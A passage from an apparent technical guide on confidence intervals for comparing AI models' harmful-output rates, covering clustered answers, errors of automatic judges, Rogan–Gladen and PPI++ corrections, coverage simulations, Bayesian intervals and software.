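Sharing questions and averaging answers therefore work best together. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates the smallest difference between two typical models that would be statistically significant:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
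| Separate questions, one answer | 12 points |
| Separate questions, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Shared questions, one answer | 8 points |
| Shared questions, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

The spread between repeated runs of the same prompts measures only the answer noise. That is enough for a conclusion about those exact prompts, but not about the wider population of prompts they represent. The relative sizes of answer noise and prompt noise also depend on temperature. On CRUXEval, another coding test, answer noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise was larger at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

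### Intervals for clustered answers

The easiest way to correct a Wilson interval is to divide both the number of harmful answers and the total number of answers by the design effect. Suppose the candidate answers each of 200 violence prompts ten times, and 100 of the 2,000 answers are harmful. With a design effect of 5.5, the formula uses 18.2 harmful answers in 364, and the interval runs from 3.2% to 7.7%. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give 4.1% to 6.0%. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) makes a similar substitution in the classical Fieller interval. *Confidence Intervals and Tests for Comparisons of Binomial Proportions or Poisson Rates* (Laud, 2026) documents R software that can calculate a Wilson-based interval from the counts in each cluster and report the within-cluster correlation.

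Evaluators estimating that correlation should subtract the extra variance that comes from having only K answers per prompt, which exaggerates the differences between prompts. This extra variance equals the variance of single answers to a prompt divided by K. When Wang skipped this step with five answers per question on MATH500, his estimates of the prompt noise between two models were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. If a category has no harmful answers, evaluators can't estimate the correlation from its data and have to borrow one from another category or an earlier test.

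Repeated answers also increase the correlation between the two models' rates. With ten answers and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, each model's variance falls to 5.5 / 10 = 55% of its value with one answer. The covariance stays the same because it comes only from the prompts, so the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.55 = 0.55. If the observed rates stayed the same, the running example's Fieller interval with additive-interval limits would change as follows. The third row uses 364 effective answers per category, which puts the candidate's lower limit 0.85 points below its weighted rate and the reference's upper limit 1.60 points above its own:

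| Data for each category | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| 200 separate prompts per model, one answer each | 0.29 to 0.92 |
| The same 200 prompts, one answer each | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| The same 200 prompts, ten answers each | 0.38 to 0.70 |
| Ten answers each, wrongly treated as 2,000 separate prompts per model | 0.42 to 0.61 |

The cluster bootstrap accounts for shared prompts and repeated answers without requiring an estimate of any correlation. It draws 200 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 200 in each category, and keeps all of both models' answers to each prompt drawn. It then calculates the ratio of the weighted rates. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. If the prompts were made from templates, the bootstrap must draw whole templates instead. When a template supplies prompts to several categories, each draw of that template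 must include its prompts in all of them.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, where his formulas give the standard error directly, but accepts it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. A ratio of weighted rates from clustered, shared prompts is a reasonable case for the bootstrap if no important count is zero. If a category has no harmful answers, every resample of it will have none either.

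## Errors made by the automatic judge

All the intervals so far treat the judge's labels as correct. If the judge mislabels answers, a larger test only narrows the interval around the wrong ratio.

### False alarms pull the ratio toward 1

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. On average, a model's observed rate is

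sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the candidate's true rate is 2% and the reference's is 0.5%, a ratio of 4. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, the observed rates are

- Candidate: 0.95 × 2% + 0.02 × 98% = 3.86%
- Reference: 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.02 × 99.5% = 2.47%.

The observed ratio is 1.57. With 12,000 prompts per model, its 95% interval would run from 1.36 to 1.81, which is narrow but far below 4.

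Nearly all the answers are harmless, so even a 2% false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. False alarms account for 1.99 percentage points of the reference model's 2.47% flag rate. They add almost the same amount to the candidate model's rate, which moves the ratio of the two rates toward 1.

Missed harmful answers don't have this effect. If the specificity were perfect, a sensitivity of 95% would multiply both rates by 0.95 and leave the ratio at 4. Small losses of specificity do much more damage:

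| Specificity (sensitivity 95%) | Candidate, observed | Reference, observed | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.90% | 0.48% | 4.00 |
| 99.9% | 2.00% | 0.57% | 3.48 |
| 99% | 2.88% | 1.47% | 1.96 |
| 98% | 3.86% | 2.47% | 1.57 |
| 90% | 11.70% | 10.43% | 1.12 |

The judge's errors distort the difference between the rates less than they distort the ratio. With a specificity of 98%, the difference falls only from 1.5 to 1.4 percentage points, because the false alarms mostly cancel in the subtraction.

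Many judges have a specificity far below 98%. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations with AI companions. Their false-alarm rates on harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%, with a median of 26%. Even the judge with the 3% rate would make the ratio of 4 appear to be 1.4 if it caught 95% of harmful answers.

Other judges mostly err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers. For one judge, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by up to 20 to 1. Such a judge understates both models' rates but could still give roughly the right ratio.

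### Does the bias cancel in AILuminate?

Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, and acknowledge that it therefore has a high false-alarm rate. They argue that the reference system's score has "the same bias", and that this substantially reduces the effect on grades.

This is right about missed violations, which lower both scores by the same factor. It is also right for a system exactly as harmful as the reference, since the ratio stays at 1. For other systems, the false alarms do not cancel. Subtracting 1 from the true ratio, multiplying by

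(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × reference's true rate / reference's observed rate,

and adding 1 gives the observed ratio. If the reference's true rate is 1% and the judge is the one from the example, the multiplier is 0.32. Under AILuminate's grading rule, the results would be:

| True ratio | Observed ratio | Grade without judging errors | Grade with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | Excellent | Good |
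| 0.4 | 0.81 | Very Good | Good |
| 1 | 1.00 | Good | Good |
| 2 | 1.32 | Fair | Good |
| 4 | 1.95 | Poor | Fair |
| 8 | 3.22 | Poor | Poor |

The grades cluster around Good. A perfectly safe system could not reach Very Good, and a system twice as harmful as the reference would receive a Good. Yet MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes good grades as a sign that risk is no higher than the reference models'.

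The cancellation works better when the false-alarm rate is small relative to the reference's true rate. If the reference's true rate were 20%, the multiplier would be 0.90, and a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.90. But AILuminate takes its reference from the best-scoring open systems, so the reference's true rate may well be low.

Tuning the judge to miss few violations makes sense for finding harmful answers but is a poor choice for estimating a ratio of rare harms. A judge with only 70% sensitivity but 99.9% specificity would reduce the earlier ratio of 4 to 3.33, instead of to 1.57. However, it would understate how often each model gives harmful answers.

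### When the judge's errors differ between models

The cancellation argument also assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which equal overall accuracy is not enough. Attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the observed success rates average 46% and 60%. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first system, and 90% and 70% for the second.

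When harms are rare, much smaller differences are enough to distort the ratio. If two models both have a true rate of 1%, and the judge's specificity is 99% for one and 97% for the other, the observed rates are 1.94% and 3.92%, so the second model appears twice as harmful. In the example with true rates of 2% and 0.5%, a specificity of 99% for the candidate and 97% for the reference would reverse the result, giving an observed ratio of 0.83.

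An automatic judge may be more accurate for one model than for another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy varied with the model being judged and the category of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model.

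### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the sensitivity and specificity are known, an evaluator can work backward from the observed rate. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. In the example, J is 0.93, and the corrected rates are 1.86% / 0.93 = 2% and 0.465% / 0.93 = 0.5%.

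If the judge has the same error rates for both models, J cancels from the ratio:

corrected ratio = (candidate's observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (reference's observed rate − false-alarm rate).

The evaluator then doesn't need to know the sensitivity. By contrast, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that for the difference between two models' rates, the subtracted false-alarm rate cancels and the division by J remains.

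The correction is harder to apply across categories because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Applying a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of 95% to every category of the running example would change the weighted rates from 2.9% and 5.7% to 0.97% and 3.98%, and the ratio from 0.51 to 0.24. But it would give the candidate a rate of −2.2% on privacy. A judge with a specificity of 98% would have less than a 2% chance of flagging none of 200 harmless privacy answers, so the judge's specificity in that category is probably higher than 98%.

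*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges' verdicts vary with the kind of harm. If J differs between categories, it no longer cancels from the ratio, so evaluators should correct each category's harmful-output rate with that category's own error rates before applying the weights.

### An interval for the corrected ratio

Evaluators estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labeled. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 answers that people consider harmless. The estimated false-alarm rate is then 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The reference's observed rate is only 0.47 points above 2%, so this standard error alone is almost as large as the difference.

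Both corrected rates use the same estimated false-alarm rate, so they are correlated even if the models answered separate prompts. If that estimate is too high, both corrected rates are too low. With 12,000 prompts per model and this calibration set, the correlation is 0.89. The Fieller method needs the squared standard error of the false-alarm estimate added to each model's variance and used as the covariance between the two corrected rates.

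The table applies the classical Fieller formula to the expected counts for true rates of 2% and 0.5%:

| Labels | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 3.1 to 5.5 |
| Imperfect judge, no correction | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| Corrected, false-alarm rate known exactly | 2.4 to 10.0 |
| Corrected, false-alarm rate from 10,000 harmless answers | 2.3 to 22 |
| Corrected, false-alarm rate from 1,000 harmless answers | at least 1.9, with no upper limit |

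The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and the only one that misses the true ratio. The last interval has no upper limit because the reference model's corrected rate is only about one standard error above zero. It still shows that the candidate is worse, because an error in the false-alarm rate cannot make two different observed rates equal. Ignoring the correlation between the two corrected rates would wrongly reduce its lower limit from 1.9 to 1.1.

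Bootstrapping has the same problem. Fiedler resamples the test and calibration data to get intervals for differences. In this example, however, the reference model's corrected rate would be zero or negative in about 16% of resamples, making the ratio meaningless.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval for a single corrected rate that includes the calibration error and cuts off values below 0 or above 1. If the calibration set also had 100 harmful answers and the judge caught 95 of them, this interval for the reference would run from 0% to 1.4%. The cutoff excludes negative rates, but the ratio still has no upper limit because its denominator could be zero.

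### How well corrections work

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that correctly classified 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. The uncorrected interval had coverage close to zero except at a few values of the true accuracy, while the corrected interval had coverage close to 95% at every simulated value. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates had 95% to 99% coverage.

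Intervals with good coverage can be very wide. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 90% intervals on three pairs of models from the same site, using two judges and 10% of the votes for calibration. Uncorrected intervals had 0% coverage in three of the six cases. The Rogan–Gladen intervals had 100% coverage, but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction divides by J, which magnifies every error when J is small, and these judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

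Chen and colleagues prefer a form of prediction-powered inference called PPI++. It starts from the average human label in the calibration set, then adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the judge's average labels in the test and calibration sets. If the judge is poor, the multiple shrinks toward zero and the method relies on the human labels. Its intervals had close to 90% coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The simple formula would give widths of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the judges added little information.

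A judge adds even less information when harms are rare. If people labeled 1,000 random answers from the example's reference model, whose harmful-output rate is 0.5%, the estimate from those labels alone would have a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. PPI++ would lower this to 0.20, but using the labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction would raise it to 0.50. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, the correction would beat human labels alone only if the judge's specificity were above about 99.6%.

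In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) study the related problem of certifying that one model's failure rate is below a limit. They call the loss from having to estimate the judge's error rates the "Oracle Gap". In our example, suppose the limit is 1% and the chance of wrongly certifying a model must be at most 5%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, their formula would certify a model whose observed rate corresponded to a true rate of up to 0.73%. If the error rates were instead estimated from the calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful answers, the cut-off would fall to 0.18%.

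### Sharing one calibration set between two models

Calibrating the judge on one model and using the same error rates for another saves human labels, but Fiedler found that it can make a comparison worse. He used multiple-choice questions with known answers and asked judges whether a model's reasoning led to the correct one. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy between Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

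| Method | Mathematics, true difference +0.3 | Biology, true difference +4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

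In biology, the shared correction gave a confident but wrong ranking of the two models, and its estimate was further off than the one from the raw labels. The gap in J between Gemma (0.09) and Qwen (0.38) was a warning sign. Even PPI++ missed the true difference in this category. In mathematics, the shared correction also failed, although the J values were closer (0.40 and 0.52) and the interval for their difference included zero. Finding no significant difference in J is therefore not enough to justify using a shared correction.

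Fiedler also derives the error from using model B's calibration for model A:

[true rate × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − true rate) × (A's specificity − B's)] / B's J.

For rare harms, the specificity term has the largest effect. Suppose evaluators calibrate the judge on the candidate's outputs and find a specificity of 98%, but its specificity on the reference's outputs is 97%. The reference's corrected rate is then 1.57% instead of 0.5%, and the ratio falls from 4 to 1.3. If the specificity on the reference's outputs is 99%, the reference's corrected rate is −0.57% and the ratio is meaningless.

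### Checking the flagged answers

When harm is rare, people can remove the false alarms by checking every answer that the judge flags. In the example with 12,000 prompts per model, they would check about 760 answers, fewer than in the smaller calibration set. They would confirm about 228 harmful answers from the candidate and 57 from the reference. The ratio would be 4, with an interval from 3.1 to 5.5, which is about as good as with a perfect judge.

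This works only if people label the flagged answers correctly and the judge misses the same share of both models' harmful answers. If the judge caught 95% of the candidate's harmful answers but 70% of the reference's, the ratio would be 5.4. Evaluators can check for such a gap by having people label a random sample of each model's unflagged answers, but at these rates only about 1 in 1,000 of the candidate's unflagged answers and 1 in 4,000 of the reference's would be harmful. Evaluators could measure the share the judge catches with far fewer labels by running it on a separate set of known harmful answers from each model, provided those answers resemble the ones in the test.

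## How the intervals perform in simulations and against other methods

The theory behind MOVER guarantees 95% coverage only in very large samples, so statisticians measure coverage in smaller samples by simulating data with known true rates. Tang did this for his stratified intervals, but used rates far higher than those of most harmful outputs.

### Tang's simulations

Tang generated one million data sets for each setting. His main design had 80 people across two strata. In the balanced version, each group had 24 people in the first stratum and 16 in the second. In the unbalanced version, the first stratum had 12 controls and 36 treated people, and the second had 8 controls and 24 treated people. The control rate in each stratum was 12%, 24%, 36%, 48% or 60%, which makes 25 combinations, and the true ratio was 1 or 1.5. A second design with three strata, 96 people and 27 combinations of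 rates gave similar results.

Tang considers coverage between 94.5% and 95.5% highly satisfactory. With Mantel–Haenszel weights, he found:

| Interval for the ratio | Coverage with the same ratio in both strata, 80 people |
|---|---|
| Fieller, additive-interval | At least 94.5% in nearly all settings |
| Log-ratio, additive-interval | Similar to the Fieller version |
| Fieller, additive-variance | Slightly below 94.5% in a few unbalanced settings |
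| Log-ratio, additive-variance | Above 97.5% more often than the other MOVER intervals |
| Delta method | Too low in about half the unbalanced settings with a ratio of 1.5, good elsewhere |
| Greenland–Robins | Same pattern as the delta method |

He gives exact figures for tests of whether two rates differ. These also apply to the Fieller intervals, because testing for a difference of zero is the same as testing for a ratio of 1. With true rates of 10% and 60% in the two strata and no difference between the groups, subtracting his false-alarm rates from 100% gives the coverage:

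| People per group in each stratum | Classical Fieller | Additive-variance | Additive-interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.57% | 95.21% | 95.36% |
| 100 | 94.76% | 95.09% | 95.12% |
| 200 | 94.87% | 95.02% | 95.03% |

The differences are small and hardly matter with 200 people. The Fieller and log-ratio versions of the additive-interval method also have similar coverage, so Tang's main reason for preferring Fieller is how it handles zero counts.

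### The Greenland–Robins interval

Sander Greenland and James Robins published the usual variance formula for the logarithm of the Mantel–Haenszel ratio in 1985. Let w be a category's Mantel–Haenszel weight, p₁ and p₀ the two models' rates, and p̄ the harmful share of both models' answers combined. The variance is

sum of w(p̄ − p₁p₀) / [(sum of w × p₁) × (sum of w × p₀)].

In the running example, the estimated variance of the log pooled ratio is 0.084, so the interval around the pooled ratio of 0.5 runs from 0.28 to 0.88. The variance formula also works with many tiny strata. If two models share prompts and every prompt is its own stratum, the formula reduces to the variance used in the paired log-ratio interval.

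The derivation assumes that the ratio is the same in every stratum. Tang tested what happens when it differs by setting the true ratio to 1 in one stratum and 1.5 in the other. With 80 people, the delta method tended to have low coverage. With 8,000, every ratio interval except Greenland–Robins had coverage very close to 95%. Vanderbeek and colleagues nevertheless repeat Noma and Nagashima's claim that the formula remains valid in such cases.

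Comparing the Greenland–Robins variance formula with the delta method's supports Tang, but the error can be small. In his unbalanced design with control rates of 12% and 60%, the Greenland–Robins variance is about 3% too low, which would give coverage of 94.6% however many people took part. For rare harms, the two formulas nearly agree if the ratio of candidate answers to reference answers is the same in every category. Lost answers can make that ratio differ between categories, as in the earlier two-category example, where API failures removed 400 of the candidate's 500 answers in category B. There the Greenland–Robins variance is about 9% too low, and coverage would be 94%.

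Simulations from meta-analysis, which combines separate studies much as a benchmark combines categories, are more favorable to the method. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison in which Mantel–Haenszel intervals had good coverage. In its own simulations, most methods' intervals contained the true ratio more often than intended when there were few studies, but the Mantel–Haenszel interval's coverage approached the intended level as the number of studies grew.

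### Checking code against the mouse data

Before running any simulation, evaluators should check that their code reproduces a published result. Tang's mouse experiment is suitable because he gives the counts:

| Stratum | Treated mice with cancer | Untreated mice with cancer | Mantel–Haenszel weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 16 | 5 of 79 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 2 of 16 | 3 of 87 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 4 of 18 | 10 of 90 | 0.275 |
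| 4 | 1 of 15 | 3 of 82 | 0.233 |

With these counts, the steps of the additive-interval method give the following values:

| Step | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rate | 16.87% | 6.31% |
| Multiplier m | 1.003 | 1.017 |
| Lower limit | 9.90% | 4.21% |
| Upper limit | 27.74% | 9.47% |

The ratio is 2.674, and Tang's published 95% intervals are:

| Method | Interval for the ratio |
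|---|---|
| Fieller, additive-interval | 1.373 to 5.093 |
| Log-ratio, additive-interval | 1.368 to 5.080 |
| Fieller, additive-variance | 1.442 to 5.033 |
| Log-ratio, additive-variance | 1.370 to 5.688 |
| Delta method | 1.369 to 5.222 |
| Greenland–Robins | 1.366 to 5.234 |

Every count in these data is above zero, so code that passes this check can still fail on a category with a zero count. The running example is a useful second check because the candidate has a zero count on privacy.

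### A simulation for rare harms

Tang's simulations included small counts. With 20 controls and a 12% rate, a control group has 2.4 events on average, and 7.8% of such groups have none. But Tang replaced every data set in which either group had no events, so his results do not show how the methods behave in those cases. Zero counts are much more common in safety tests. If a model's true rate is 0.1% in each of 12 categories and it answers 100 prompts in each, it gives no harmful answers in 30% of tests.

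With more strata, the additive-interval method can narrow each Wilson interval further, which worsens its fault with zero counts. Good coverage with two or three strata is therefore weak evidence of good coverage with a dozen sparse ones.

An evaluator can test the methods on a planned evaluation as follows:

1. Fix the 12 weights and the number of prompts per category. Choose reference rates between 0.1% and 5%, with several categories near the bottom of that range.
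2. Choose the candidate's rates. Use the same ratio in every category in some runs (for example 0.5, 1 and 2), and let the ratio vary between categories in others. Calculate the true ratio of weighted rates for each run.
3. Draw each category's count for each model from a binomial distribution, and repeat this 100,000 times. Random error in the estimated coverage will then be about 0.14 percentage points either way.
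4. Keep every sample, including those in which one or both models gave no harmful answers.
5. Calculate all the intervals from the same samples. For the additive-interval method, try both ways of estimating the standard error of an empty category, from the simple formula and from the width of the Wilson interval.
6. Count separately how often the true ratio lies below the interval and how often it lies above. Also record how many intervals have no upper limit, and the coverage of the rest.

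For methods that give no interval when a count is zero, the evaluator should report coverage twice, once treating each missing interval as running from zero to infinity and once counting it as a miss. If the real test will give both models the same prompts or collect several answers per prompt, the simulation has to generate answers with the same correlations.

Laud's simulations of stratified intervals are a good model for the second step. He used 2, 4, 10 or 20 strata, sometimes with one stratum ten times as large as the others, and drew each stratum's ratio from a lognormal distribution around the overall ratio. His overall rates were 10% and 20%, again far above most harmful-output rates. For a single category, he listed every plausible pair of counts and added up the probabilities of those whose interval missed the true value, which avoided random error.

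### Score intervals

Score intervals also exist for separate prompts. To test a proposed ratio r, the method finds the pair of rates with ratio r that best fits the data in each category, then calculates the standard error from those rates. Olli Miettinen and Markku Nurminen published the best-known version in 1985.

In the running example with its fixed weights, the Miettinen–Nurminen score test gives an interval from 0.286 to 0.902, close to MOVER's 0.287 to 0.921. The agreement is even better with more events. CRAN's guide to stratified tables has an example with two strata and about 700 people in each, 48 events in one group and 68 in the other, and rates of 6% to 11%. The MOVER and Greenland–Robins intervals below, calculated from the guide's counts, use Mantel–Haenszel weights:

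| Method | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Miettinen–Nurminen score | 0.696 | 0.489 to 0.990 |
| Fieller, additive-interval | 0.696 | 0.489 to 0.990 |
| Greenland–Robins | 0.696 | 0.488 to 0.992 |
| Inverse-variance | 0.699 | 0.489 to 0.998 |
| Inverse-variance, random effects | 0.701 | 0.454 to 1.084 |

The last interval is wider because it treats the prompt categories as a random sample of possible categories whose true ratios differ. It suits an evaluator who wants to generalize to kinds of harm the benchmark does not include. The other intervals are appropriate for a weighted rate over the benchmark's own categories.

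Laud's skewness correction is also available for separate prompts, and he calls it essential for rate ratios in his 2017 paper. He checked the corrected intervals for true rates below 5%, with 600 observations in one group and 200 in the other, and reports that they performed well with rare events too. These settings are closer to a safety evaluation than Tang's, but they included only one stratum.

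Stratified score intervals assume the same ratio in every category. If the ratios vary, the standard error can be wrong even when the weights are fixed. In the two-category example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and equal numbers of prompts, the standard error would be only about 1% too large.

Double-zero categories are a bigger problem. Their best-fitting rates are both zero, whatever r is, so they add nothing to the standard error. If privacy were a double-zero category with a weight of 0.7, the score interval would be the same as if the evaluator had dropped privacy. The Greenland–Robins formula has the same flaw, but MOVER includes the uncertainty about double-zero categories. Tang's earlier paper, *Score confidence intervals and sample sizes for stratified comparisons of binomial proportions* (2020), recommends the score method for a small number of moderate or large strata. That recommendation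 doesn't cover a dozen categories with hardly any harmful answers.

### The bootstrap

Resampling cannot produce harmful answers where a model gave none. If the candidate gave no harmful answers in any category, every resampled ratio is zero, so both limits of the interval are zero. If the reference gave none, every resampled ratio has a denominator of zero.

The interval can also have no upper limit when the reference model gives few harmful answers. If it gives three in 200 prompts in one category, about 4.9% of resamples contain none, which is more than the 2.5% the interval leaves out at the top. With four harmful answers, the share is 1.8% and the upper limit is finite. The classical Fieller interval also needs at least four harmful answers in this case to have a finite upper limit.

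### Bayesian models and small AI evaluations

The simplest Bayesian model gives each rate a beta distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, x harmful answers out of n give a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. Each simulated ratio comes from drawing a rate for every category and model from these distributions, computing each model's weighted sum, and dividing one sum by the other. The interval is the middle 95% of several thousand such ratios.

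Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend this approach for small evaluations. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in the Wald interval. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, drawing 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and generating 200 data sets for each accuracy and test size. With 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval had coverage of only 92.5%. Bootstrap coverage was also below 95%, despite 10,000 resamples per interval. Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95%, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

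Averaging coverage over all accuracies hides how badly the Wald interval performs when failures are rare. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, a 100-prompt test produces no harmful answers 37% of the time, and the Wald interval's coverage is only 63%. Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals both have coverage of about 92% at that rate, much better than Wald but still below 95%.

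Bowyer and colleagues also compared two models, using the odds ratio and the difference in accuracy. The odds for a rate p are p/(1 − p), so the odds ratio is close to the rate ratio when both rates are low. The Bayesian intervals again had good coverage. Fisher's exact test gave intervals for the odds ratio that were too wide, and 43.5% were infinite with 3 questions and 1.9% with 100. When related questions formed clusters, only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every test size.

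These results favor the uniform prior more than they should, because the true accuracies in the main experiments were drawn from that same uniform distribution. A Bayesian interval always has exactly the intended coverage when averaged over its own prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and some fixed accuracies, the most extreme being 95%, and found that a mismatch with the prior could make the Bayesian intervals too wide in small samples. Laud examined each combination of true rates separately and found that Bayesian intervals with uniform priors performed relatively poorly. With Jeffreys priors, they performed about as well as MOVER with Jeffreys limits.

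The uniform prior is a poor default for rare harms because it in effect adds one harmful and one harmless answer to every category. In the running example, it raises the weighted rates from 2.9% and 5.7% to 3.4% and 6.1%, and their ratio from 0.51 to 0.55. With true rates of 0.2% and 0.1% in every category and 1,000 prompts in each, the estimated rates would average about 0.3% and 0.2%, so a true ratio of 2 would be estimated as about 1.5. A system with no violations in AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would get an estimated rate of 0.1%, the maximum for the grade Excellent.

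The method for models that share questions needs a further change when harms are rare. It draws 10,000 pairs of rates from the uniform prior and gives more weight to pairs that fit the data better. On average, only one of those pairs has both rates below 1%, so the interval would depend on a handful of draws. Drawing mostly low rates, and adjusting the weights to compensate, would solve this.

### Software

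No single package covers all the methods:

| Interval | Software |
|---|---|
| MOVER for weighted rates | SAS code in Tang's supplement |
| MOVER for one category | moverci in the R package ratesci |
| Wilson and Clopper–Pearson | binomtest in Python's SciPy |
| Greenland–Robins | metabin in the R package meta |
| Score, with or without skewness correction | scoreci in ratesci |
| Miettinen–Nurminen score | RRmn in the R package sasLM |
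| Bayesian | SciPy and NumPy, or bayes_evals from Bowyer and colleagues |

SciPy's Wilson function takes a confidence level instead of a multiplier, so for the additive-interval method the evaluator has to convert m into a level first. In the running example, the candidate's m of 1.274 corresponds to a level of 79.7%.

The scoreci function in *ratesci* (Laud, 2026) lets users enter their own category weights and otherwise uses Mantel–Haenszel weights for ratios. Users also have to request a ratio and a stratified analysis, because by default the function calculates a separate difference for each category. According to CRAN's guide, sasLM and ratesci agree to eight decimal places on the Miettinen–Nurminen interval, even when some strata have zero counts, so evaluators can use either package to check the other.
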